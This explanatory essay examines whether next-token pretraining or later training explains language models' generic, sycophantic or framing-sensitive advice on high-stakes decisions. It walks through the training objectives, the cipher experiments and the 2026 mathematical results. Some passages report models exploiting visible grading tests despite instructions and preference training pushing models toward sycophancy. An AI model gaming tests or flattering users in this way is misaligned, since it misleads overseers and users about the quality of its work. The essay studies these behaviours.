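# Does next-token prediction explain why language models give unreliable advice on high-stakes decisions?

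## What is the dispute, and how is a language model trained?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly picking the next word or word fragment. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing. People now use them for drafting, translation, programming and advice. Some of the advice is poor, and researchers disagree about why. Some attribute it to the first stage of training, in which the model learns only to predict text. Others put more weight on what developers and users do with the model afterwards.

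Suppose the owner of a firm that makes kitchen appliances asks a model whether to compete on low cost or move to a premium product. The kind of answer at issue recommends the premium product, warns that a cheap one will become a commodity, mentions brand and innovation, and perhaps adds that the firm can do both. It reads well, but it would suit a maker of bicycles or office chairs equally well because it doesn't depend on this firm's costs, its rivals' factories or what its customers will pay. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reported on a study in which seven models, given choices of this general sort, mostly chose the same fashionable option.

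The owner's decision is a high-stakes judgement, meaning a choice that is hard to reverse and that nobody can check for correctness before committing to it. A programmer who takes a model's advice on a sorting routine can test the code before releasing it, but an owner cannot see how the next five years will turn out before closing a production line.

The dispute concerns five failures. Advice can be so generic that it would suit any firm or country as well as the one that asked. In simulated crises, models acting as governments have chosen moves that escalate the conflict. Models shift their answers towards what the user appears to believe or want, which researchers call sycophancy. They invent facts and sources and present them as confidently as real ones. Their recommendations can also reverse when someone rewords the question without changing the facts, which is called sensitivity to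 framing.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and pairs each stretch of text with the token that comes next. In an example from the LessWrong essay *next token prediction is a misleading term*, "The cat sat on the mat" produces pairs such as "The" with "cat" and "The cat" with "sat". Given the text in a pair, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Current models still begin this way, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but those that reason at length before answering also depend on reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more probable.

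The algorithm works by reducing a quantity called the loss. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives it as a sum over tokens; dividing by the number of tokens N turns it into an average:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log q(next token | preceding text)

Here q is the model's probability. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the sum. With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 if its probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

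The formula also fixes what a perfect model would do. Let p(v | c) be the frequency with which token v follows the preceding text c in the kind of writing on which the model trains. The expected loss at c splits into two parts:

−Σ p(v | c) log q(v | c) = −Σ p(v | c) log p(v | c) + Σ p(v | c) log [p(v | c) / q(v | c)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable writers are at that point and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Averaging over all preceding texts gives the same split for the whole loss. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by reducing the divergence, and the model with the lowest possible loss gives each continuation the probability with which people write it.

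Suppose that after a certain description of a manufacturer, 70% of writers recommend the premium product and 30% recommend low cost, and that each recommendation is a single token. A model that matches those frequencies has an expected loss of 0.61, which is the entropy of the writers' recommendations. A model that puts 99% on the premium product has an expected loss of 1.39, and one that puts 99% on low cost has an expected loss of 3.23. That last figure would be the same even if low cost were the right choice for the manufacturer, because the loss doesn't measure whether a recommendation is right. The 70% is specific to that description, so if added details would lead most writers to recommend low cost, the ideal model would give low cost the higher probability.

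Few developers publish their whole training sequence, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the timetable for the version with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining covered about 5.5 trillion tokens. A shorter "midtraining" phase followed, on text rich in code, mathematics and questions with answers, and then a phase on long documents. These three phases took about 47 days and produced the base model. Post-training took about 9 more days. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining text to prepare the model for post-training, which complicates any claim that base models simply reflect human writing.

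A base model continues documents. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reports that a small base model, given the prompt "List three causes of World War I", produced a page from a homework-help website, with user names and timestamps. Instruction tuning, the usual next step, trains the model on example requests with good replies. It uses the same loss as pretraining, as Lambert and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) both point out. The training text is different, and only the tokens of the reply count towards the loss.

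Preference training does change the objective. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters will prefer. Write r(x, y) for its score of answer y to prompt x, π for the model in training and π₀ for the model at the start of this stage. Training then looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the model's own answers, D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes. Without it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the model may learn to exploit those mistakes instead of improving its answers. (Olmo 3 used a variant, direct preference optimisation, which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model.)

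The best π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so training shifts the starting model towards answers with high reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this result as a theorem. With the earlier 70–30 split and β set to 0.5, the premium share rises to about 95% if the reward model scores the premium recommendation one point higher, and falls to 24% if it scores the low-cost recommendation one point higher. The final behaviour depends on both the starting probabilities and the reward, which is the main reason the two explanations are hard to distinguish. An answer that starts with zero probability also stays at zero. In practice, a model gives every token some positive probability, but it learns only from answers it produces, so rare answers are hard to reinforce.

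The two objectives also penalize omissions very differently. Under the pretraining loss, a model that gave zero probability to something 30% of writers say would incur an infinite loss. Under the preference objective, a model that always recommended the premium product would diverge from the 70–30 starting model by only log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. A modest reward can outweigh that divergence penalty, so preference training can narrow a range of answers that pretraining would have preserved.

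Outcome training replaces the reward model, which predicts human preferences, with a check of whether the answer is correct. In one of Lambert's examples, the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 77. The language model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more probable. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same questions. Many developers drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the check is harder to fool than a reward model. The reward no longer depends on what people usually write or what raters enjoy reading.

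The starting model still matters, because it learns nothing from a question it solves every time or never, when all its answers earn the same reward. Developers therefore often keep only the questions it solves between 20 and 80% of the time. High-stakes judgement is also, by definition, hard to train this way, because no program can return a 1 or a 0 for a decision like the appliance maker's on the day the owner asks.

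### From a trained model to an answer

Prompting and sampling shape an answer after training has ended, without changing the parameters. The prompt is the text that the model continues. In a chat product, it includes markers that separate the speakers and often a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see. Developers use the system prompt to supply the date, for example, or to correct an unwanted habit. In the formulas above, a new prompt changes the preceding text c but not q. Telling a model that it works for a discount manufacturer may change its recommendation, so an experiment with a single prompt measures the combined effect of the model and the prompt.

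Sampling turns probabilities into words. The network's last step assigns a score z to each token and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) writes as exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary. A setting called temperature divides every score by a number T before the softmax is applied. At T = 1, the sampler follows the trained probabilities. At T = 0.5, the 70–30 split in favor of the premium product becomes 84–16, and at T = 0.1 the sampler picks the premium product more than 99.9% of the time. As T approaches 0, it picks the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) treats greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1 as two different models that come from one trained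 predictor.

A model that learned a 70–30 split can thus give the same recommendation a hundred times. The University of New Mexico researchers ran their comparison at a temperature of 0.1, and their base model sometimes fell into loops, repeating variations on one phrase or question. They attributed this partly to the low temperature, so at least some of what looks like a defect in a base model comes from the sampling.

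### Four things that people call next-token prediction

In its strictest sense, "next-token prediction" refers to a training loss. Pretraining and instruction tuning use this loss, but preference training and outcome training do not.

Often, though, the complaint is about the training text. If business writing praises premium products, a model that learns from it will tend to praise them too. A model trained with the same loss on audited company results would give different advice. Someone who blames the text should therefore want different data rather than a different loss.

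Other writers use "next-token prediction" to mean generation, in which the model outputs one token, adds it to the text and runs again. Post-training does not change this, so a model that has just been trained on outcomes still writes one token at a time. The LessWrong essay compares this to driving, where the driver makes one turn at a time along a route chosen beforehand. It cites work by the AI company Anthropic on a model that, when writing verse, represented an upcoming rhyme well before the end of the line. However, diffusion models, which are less common as chatbots, do not output their tokens in order.

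The phrase "next-token prediction" can also refer to the design of the network, which in most current models is a Transformer. The network turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, and an output layer uses them to compute a score for each possible next token. This design does not determine the loss used in training. Developers routinely replace the output layer with one that produces a single score and use the network as a reward model.

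Much of the public argument switches between these senses. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, objects to inferring a model's inner workings from its loss. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a network trained to predict text may contain whatever machinery helped it predict, including machinery for doing arithmetic properly. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the loss that a model cannot reason, but it does not address what the loss implies about the model's output. If 70% of writers recommend the premium product, a network with superb internal reasoning, trained to perfection on the pretraining loss alone, would work out that percentage and recommend the product 70% of the time.

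### How strong is the pretraining explanation meant to be?

The pretraining explanation is that the next-token objective by itself produces language models' failures in high-stakes judgement. People commit to this view to very different degrees, so the evidence that would count against them also differs.

The strongest version of the claim is that the training objective makes the failures unavoidable. The LessWrong essay describes a popular form of this argument, in which language models cannot do certain things because they are next-token predictors. Because this is a claim of impossibility, a single model that began with next-token pretraining and gives reliable advice would refute it. The claim must also hold after any training that follows pretraining. The essay argues that once reinforcement learning is complete, "there's no meaningful sense" in which the model is trying to predict a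 token. That overstates the change, at least for preference training, where the formula for the solution includes the starting model.

A more moderate position is that the next-token objective makes the failures likely unless something corrects them. On this view, models imitate human writing by default, and later training may or may not undo this. If this is right, base models should show a given failure, and it should persist wherever later training did not push against it. Failures could plausibly persist in high-stakes judgement, because checkable rewards are scarce there.

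The most cautious version of the claim is that pretraining still affects a model's behavior, alongside other causes. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) take this view of programming in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, writing that fine-tuning and prompting do not eliminate the pretraining incentive to exploit any predictive signal in the prompt. They gave five models 148 hard programming tasks, with and without the tests that would grade the code. The models solved between 15.5 and 24.4% of the tasks at the first attempt without the tests, and between 37.2 and 54.7% with the full set visible. The second range includes runs in which the prompt forbade the models to use the tests.

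The models used a signal that they were told to ignore. The experiment doesn't show whether pretraining is the reason, because it varied the prompt and not the stage of training. Outcome training on code, which rewards passing tests, could teach the same habit. The paper also describes the pretraining objective at one point as exploiting all available signals to maximise task success. That is close to the goal of outcome training, whereas the pretraining loss rewards the probable continuation whether or not it completes a task. Claims that pretraining leaves traces in a model's behaviour are easy to make and hard to refute, and they are useful only with an estimate of how large those traces are.

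### What the post-training explanation commits its holders to

Later training does change behaviour, but that alone doesn't settle the dispute. The post-training explanation is the more specific claim that later training and prompting create, remove or reshape the failures in question. Sycophancy is the standard candidate for a failure that later training creates. If raters prefer validation to correction, and confident answers to hedged ones, preference training will push a model towards validation and confidence, as the University of New Mexico researchers explain. If later training removed a failure, the base model would have it and the post-trained version would not. Reshaping covers the cases in between, such as the 70–30 split that becomes 95–5, where the direction of the bias was already in the training text and the reward supplied most of its strength.

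In the strongest form of this view, pretraining supplies vocabulary and concepts while the later rewards supply all the judgement. Lambert long described something closer to the opposite, an "elicitation" view in which post-training draws out abilities the base model already has. He now expects that view to hold only for lighter post-training. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. That share has since grown at the leading developers. Processor time is only a rough guide to influence, because a few thousand examples of instruction tuning can substantially change a model's manner.

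The post-training explanation also has a weakness, because a bias that enters through the reward, such as a preference for premium products, could still have originated in the pretraining text. Developers usually build the reward model from the instruction-tuned model, and the raters who supply its training data have read much the same kind of prose that the language model was trained on. Anyone who attributes a particular failure to post-training therefore needs to identify the stage responsible and show that the base model behaves differently with a comparable prompt at the same temperature.

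## Why would learning to predict text make a model a poor adviser?

Writers give three explanations for how learning to predict text could lead to bad advice, and often conflate them. The frequency argument is that models do best on patterns that are common in their training text, and drift towards those patterns when a case is unusual. The wrong-target argument is that text records what people say about decisions, not what would follow from each choice. The missing-feedback argument is that pretraining never penalises advice for turning out badly.

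### The frequency argument

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, applies the frequency argument to business strategy. On this account a language model picks up a vast number of patterns in writing and recombines them with a bias towards the frequent ones. Its answer to a prompt therefore expresses the centre of gravity of what people have written on the subject. (McBride uses "mean" loosely, since no model outputs a literal average.)

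The bias enters both in training, where the model learns frequent patterns better, and in answering, where the sampler discards most improbable continuations. McBride imagines that 90% of texts attribute *Hamlet* to Shakespeare and 10% to Marlowe, and expects default settings to return Shakespeare almost every time. The result depends on what those settings are. Unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 would return Marlowe one time in ten. Top-p sampling, a common alternative, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen p. With p at 0.9, Shakespeare alone reaches the threshold, so Marlowe never appears.

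Following the majority gives the right answer about *Hamlet* but the wrong one about ostriches, which many people believe bury their heads in the sand. McBride worries that profitable strategies are more like the ostrich case. A strategy that every competitor can read about gives nobody an advantage, and if rival firms consult similar models, they may all receive the same advice.

McBride ranks strategic tasks by how hard they are for models. The easiest are finding and summarising documents, combining the recorded opinions of customers and staff, and applying a standard framework to a firm. Analogies, routine calculations and simple suggestions, such as a loyalty programme for a company that sells home fitness equipment, are slightly harder. McBride judges that models fall well behind people at explaining puzzling observations, deduction, causal reasoning and devising strategies that break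 with an industry's assumptions. The hardest tasks are decisions under uncertainty, long-range planning and developing ideas that contradict several accepted facts at once. The appliance maker's choice between low cost and a premium product belongs mostly in this last group, although surveying its rivals' products would be easy.

The evidence for this ordering is uneven. McBride reports that models scored about 45% in 2020 and 72% in 2025 on an early test of finding explanations, compared with 96% for people. Older programs designed for planning solve 90 to 100% of classical planning problems, while language models solve 20 to 60%. These figures predate the models of 2026. McBride found no benchmark for the tasks that matter most to the owner of a firm, judgement under radical uncertainty and devising a really new strategy, so their place on the continuum rests on the frequency argument itself.

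McBride's main example is Apple's first iPhone. In 2006 the industry expected a phone to have physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a cut-down operating system, a plastic screen and, at the premium end, a 3G connection. Apple rejected all five. McBride argues that a model trained on all the text available in 2006 would have proposed an improved BlackBerry.

Suppose the model gave each of Apple's five choices a probability of 10%, independently of the others. It would produce the full combination about once in 100,000 attempts. That is rare, but a computer can produce 100,000 designs. It would still have no test to tell which of them was worth building. McBride comes close to this point when discussing prompts, noting that a user can order a model to reject an accepted belief but cannot know in advance which belief to reject.

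### What the cipher experiments measured

Much of McBride's evidence comes from experiments on simple puzzles. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from the training task that models would do better when a task is common in Internet text, when the correct output is probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable text. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where probability ought not to matter.

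"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's current models at the time, on eleven tasks at temperature 0. One task was decoding the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Every shift needs the same procedure, but online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and textbooks often illustrate the idea with 1. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13, but under 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2.

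To vary the output, the team took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by swapping in unlikely words, and a third by shuffling the words within each sentence of the second. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the natural sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Its errors were often fluent. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

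The sorting task has the best control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

McCoy and colleagues explain the pull with Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input amounts to maximising

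P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how common such a sentence is. Suppose a model with a weak grasp of the cipher gives the correct but odd sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong but fluent one a fit of 0.1, and the fluent sentence is 100 times as common. The correct sentence then gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 100), or about 8% of the probability. If the model has a better grasp, with fits of 0.999 and 0.001, the correct sentence gets about 91%. If its grasp is perfect, the wrong sentence has a fit of zero and gets no probability, however common it is.

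Strategic advice plausibly works the same way, with the facts about the appliance maker in place of the coded message and the popular recommendation in place of the fluent sentence. A model that can only roughly work out what the firm's costs and rivals imply would fall back on what people usually recommend. If so, the most unusual firms should get the most generic advice, and researchers could test this directly.

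McBride's use of the experiments tends to obscure two of their limits. McBride takes the failure with a shift of 2 as evidence of a basic inability to apply a rule. McCoy and colleagues expressly reject that reading. They claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, and they used plain prompts because only the comparison mattered. They also analysed only next-word prediction, leaving instruction tuning for later because pretraining lasts much longer. Both of their models had already been post-trained (OpenAI offered them as chat models), so the experiments never compared a base model with its post-trained version.

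A year later McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. The gap returned on harder tasks, such as sorting a list in which every word began with the letter i. The probability of the output still had a clearer effect, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

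These results are from 2024, and later models would presumably need harder puzzles to show the effect, but it still turns up. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, an informal test by a Substack writer, describes a riddle-like question on which DeepSeek's R1, in April 2026, reached the correct answer in its written reasoning and then abandoned it for the pattern of a familiar riddle. By May, after an update, R1 kept the correct answer. One question is weak evidence, but it fits the o1 results in suggesting that reinforcement learning weakens the pull of common patterns without removing it, and that developers can reduce it further.

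The frequency argument depends on both the training text, which supplies the frequencies, and the loss, which rewards a model for matching them. Any exaggeration of those frequencies comes from sampling settings and preference training, since the loss does not reward it. A perfect predictor would make no errors on a cipher that people always decode correctly in its training text. The errors that McCoy and colleagues measured occur because models predict imperfectly, so better models should make fewer of them.

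### The wrong-target argument

Even a perfect predictor of text would not be a good adviser. Suppose that 80% of articles about firms like the appliance maker recommend a premium product and 20% recommend low cost, but that such a firm would succeed 40% of the time with the premium product and 60% with low cost. Most of the writers are wrong, perhaps because premium products make better stories. A perfect predictor continuing such an article gives the premium product a probability of 80%, and the quality of its advice depends on how someone samples from it.

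| How the recommendation is chosen | Premium | Low cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 41% |
| Always taking the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Always recommending low cost | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The figure in the first row is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60%. Choosing the most likely answer, which engineers often do to make a model more dependable, gives the worst advice in the table. More training on these articles would not help, because the model already predicts them perfectly.

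A different context changes the prediction. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 such articles favor the premium product and 200 favor low cost, and that 5% of the first group and 60% of the second mention that customers in this market choose mainly on price. If the owner's prompt includes that fact, the relevant articles are 40 for the premium product and 120 for low cost, so the predictor gives low cost a probability of 75%. The most likely answer is then the better recommendation, because in this example the extra detail was relevant and the writers responded to it sensibly.

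Irrelevant details can change the prediction just as easily. If 60% of the articles recommending the premium product call the company's founder a visionary, and only 20% of those recommending low cost do, then mentioning the founder's vision leaves 480 articles for premium and 40 for low cost. This raises the premium share from 80% to 92%. The new prediction correctly reflects what people write about visionary founders, even though the firm's prospects haven't changed.

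The prediction also depends on the kind of document. Instead of asking for a recommendation, the owner could have the model complete a review, written ten years later, of how comparable firms had fared. If nine in ten such reviews report that the low-cost firms did better, a perfect predictor gives that finding a probability of 90%. The same network would thus complete one document with a recommendation for the premium product and another with a report that low-cost firms did better, and both would be accurate predictions. This is an important weakness in the argument, because text includes accounts, audits, trial results and post-mortems as well as opinions, and a model can predict such records only by learning something about what happens in the world.

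Even honest records of outcomes can mislead about a choice. Imagine 100 firms, half with strong brands and half with weak ones:

| | Chose premium | Succeeded | Chose low cost | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brand | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Weak brand | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| All firms | 50 | 26 (52%) | 50 | 19 (38%) |

A writer who reports only the bottom row will correctly say that premium firms succeed more often, but within each group low cost did better by ten percentage points. Firms with strong brands were more likely to succeed whatever they chose, and most of them chose the premium product. If the firms differ in no other way, an owner who copies the successful ones makes a mistake. The owner needs to know what would happen to this firm under each choice, which can't be learned just by counting how often the firms that made each choice succeeded.

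McBride makes the related complaint that language models imitate the way people talk about causes but can't reason about them. Benchmarks up to 2025 support a weaker claim. Models did well at naming a cause when the text stated it or the connection was familiar, and much worse when they had to infer what an intervention would do. They still had some ability to reason about causes, and a model trained on a statistics textbook could correct the tally in the example above if the prompt included the breakdown by brand, which a human analyst would need too.

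Some of what the owner needs to know isn't in any text. McBride lists confidential plans, the social dynamics inside an industry and the hunches of experienced managers. A user can supply confidential plans by pasting them into the prompt. Missing knowledge that nobody can put into words is a more lasting problem, though an outside consultant starts without it too.

The wrong-target argument is about the training text. If the loss stayed the same but records of each firm's circumstances, decision and result replaced the articles, the ideal predictor would forecast results instead of opinions. Such records are scarce and, as the table shows, need careful reading, but this is a shortage of data rather than a flaw in prediction itself.

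### The missing-feedback argument

The remaining argument does concern the loss. Nobody acts on the model's output during pretraining, and the earlier 70–30 example showed that the loss is the same whether or not a recommendation is right. If a model favoured low cost, the better choice in the 80–20 example, pretraining would therefore push it back towards the majority.

Chess illustrates the difference between predicting a move and choosing a good one, because games have results. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats each move as a token and a whole game as a sentence. A model trained to predict games this way must predict the loser's moves as well as the winner's. If strong players often fall into a certain trap, the model lowers its prediction error by predicting that they will. Reinforcement learning would instead have the model play and reward it for winning. The tutorial draws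 the same contrast between minimising prediction error and maximising reward, and suggests that the change of objective helps explain why o1 reasoned better than earlier models.

Business writing records some failures. An article may recommend that a firm sell a premium product, and a newspaper may report three years later that the firm closed the factory. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting both texts, and the model may well learn that such closures tend to follow such recommendations. But pretraining does not penalize the model for writing the recommendation. Before training starts, a developer could filter the text by results, deleting advice that turned out badly. The training objective would stay the same, and whoever deleted the advice would have to judge which advice was bad.

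McBride concedes that post-training with reinforcement learning from human feedback "significantly reduces false statements", including common ones such as the story about ostriches, although it does not eliminate the bias towards consensus. The reduction is possible because, under the earlier formula for preference training, a modest reward for the minority answer can outweigh the majority answer in the training text.

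However, the raters must know which answer deserves the higher score. They can look up facts about ostriches, but they can't look up whether the appliance maker should go premium, so their ratings there may favour the strategy they too have read about. Human feedback therefore weakens the frequency argument for facts that somebody can check, but weakens it much less for high-stakes judgements. In the experiment Rogelberg reported, the seven models mostly picked the same fashionable strategy, which is at least consistent with this.

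Human advisers also get little feedback. A consultant may recommend a strategy and never find out how it went, and an executive makes only a handful of strategic decisions in a career. Missing feedback therefore explains why a model might be no better than conventional opinion, but it gives less reason to expect a model to be worse than the people who would otherwise give the advice.

### The mathematical results of 2026

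McBride uses the frequency argument to predict that "LLMs, in their current architecture, will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs", a claim that can now be checked. One of the domains McBride discussed was mathematics, where models had already reached gold-medal standard on Olympiad problems. McBride attributed this largely to recombining known patterns rather than constructing new arguments. The journal *Strategy Science* accepted the paper in January 2026 and put it online in March.

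In May, an OpenAI system settled a famous open problem in one attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the system a "general-purpose reasoning model", and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) identifies the problem as Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Williams reports that OpenAI went on to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September and released hundreds of results on one day in October. According to the same article, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on November 20.

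The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checkers had accepted it. Three days after the proof appeared, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Researchers had regarded this algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

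Others besides McBride had expected less. Williams notes that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, which include Riemann and Navier–Stokes, would be solved by the end of the year. But "never" was a strong claim, and defenders of the predicted limit now need to argue that these results are not breakthroughs of the relevant kind.

One defence is that people did the creative part. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work over months and doubts that the model could have succeeded alone. That seems right about this proof, though *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the defence doesn't cover the October results,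 most of which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Another defence is that the proofs recombine known mathematics, which McBride always allowed that models could do. Torres also cites a number theorist who found that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, fits this defence less well. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She complains that the paper is horribly written and describes its central construction as "a completely new bizarre code", which does not sound typical of the existing literature.

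A defender could also fall back on the narrower form of McBride's claim, which is about ideas that contradict what experts believe. Mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so proving it overturned no consensus. The May result fits this defence less well because it disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years, as De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Models can also get good results by departing from their instructions. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is the transcript of a Claude agent that spent three and a half hours on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in August. The agent found that the approach in its brief led nowhere and reached its result by a route the brief had not suggested.

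De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a proof should give people understanding and that these proofs do not. Whether or not they are right about mathematics, the prediction about discovery remains doubtful. An owner who received correct strategic advice without a readable explanation would have a practical problem, but not the one McBride described.

The results therefore refute the claim that systems that start with next-token pretraining can only rearrange consensus. They don't show what pretraining achieves by itself, because developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with checkable answers. They also don't show that such systems can give good strategic advice. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to extend to "anything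 you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that such skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model might solve the hardest problems in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding.

This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the missing-feedback argument. A correct proof may be as improbable a piece of text as the iPhone's design was in 2006, but a checker can pick it out from any number of wrong ones, and training can then make such proofs more probable. The Lean community confirmed 17 million lines in about a day. The appliance maker, by contrast, will wait years to learn how its premium product did and will never learn how the cheaper one would have done.

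## Does the mathematics of next-token prediction make bad judgement unavoidable?

The frequency, wrong-target and missing-feedback arguments give reasons to expect poor advice, but better data or further training could fix the problems they describe. Some researchers have looked for a limit that follows mathematically from producing or learning text one token at a time. Their results depend on assumptions, and a firm like the appliance maker needs to know whether those assumptions hold when it asks for advice.

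### Writing good advice one token at a time

A common worry is that a program which commits to one word after another cannot express a considered plan. The chain rule of probability answers this. For a reply made up of tokens r₁ to rₙ to a prompt c,

P(r₁, …, rₙ | c) = P(r₁ | c) · P(r₂ | c, r₁) · … · P(rₙ | c, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Generating text one token at a time doesn't limit how good the advice can be, because some next-token predictor can match any given distribution over texts, including one of superb advice. An excellent adviser, given the appliance maker's accounts, might reply "Sell cheaply" 60% of the time, "Sell abroad" 30% and "Wait" 10%. A next-token predictor reproduces these probabilities exactly if it starts with "Sell" 90% of the time and "Wait" 10%, and follows "Sell" with "cheaply" two thirds of the time and "abroad" one third. The probability of "Sell cheaply", for example,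 is then 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The same holds for longer texts, such as a fifty-page report.

The rule doesn't give a way to find that predictor. To give "Sell" the right probability, a model may have to complete most of the analysis before it writes anything. Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that, for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a very simple next-token predictor learns to approximate it. The predictor in the theorem is linear, meaning it scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the preceding ones.

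A linear rule cannot compute even "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1, unless it first writes down an intermediate result. Let the token z be 1 when x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Then x₁ + x₂ − 2z is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each step is a weighted sum, and the second uses the token produced by the first.

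The training texts must therefore spell out the intermediate steps. Malach calls the number of steps a task needs its length complexity, and shows that more complex predictors can learn with fewer. In one experiment, a simple network with 775 million parameters, without a Transformer's attention layers, learned from worked examples to multiply four-digit numbers about as well as a Transformer with 7 billion parameters.

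Worked steps are difficult to supply for advice. A program can generate millions of correct multiplications because programmers already know the procedure. Nobody has a comparable procedure for choosing between low cost and a premium product, and consultants' reports often leave out the reasoning behind their recommendations. Malach's theorem removes one objection in principle, but it shows only that a suitable dataset exists, and the Internet may not be that dataset.

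### Compounding errors

The best-known argument for a limit comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Slides by LeCun (2024) declare that auto-regressive language models, which feed each token they generate back in as input, "are doomed". If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

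With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000 (a page or two of text), the result is 36.8%. At 10,000 tokens, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can reach at a given reliability.

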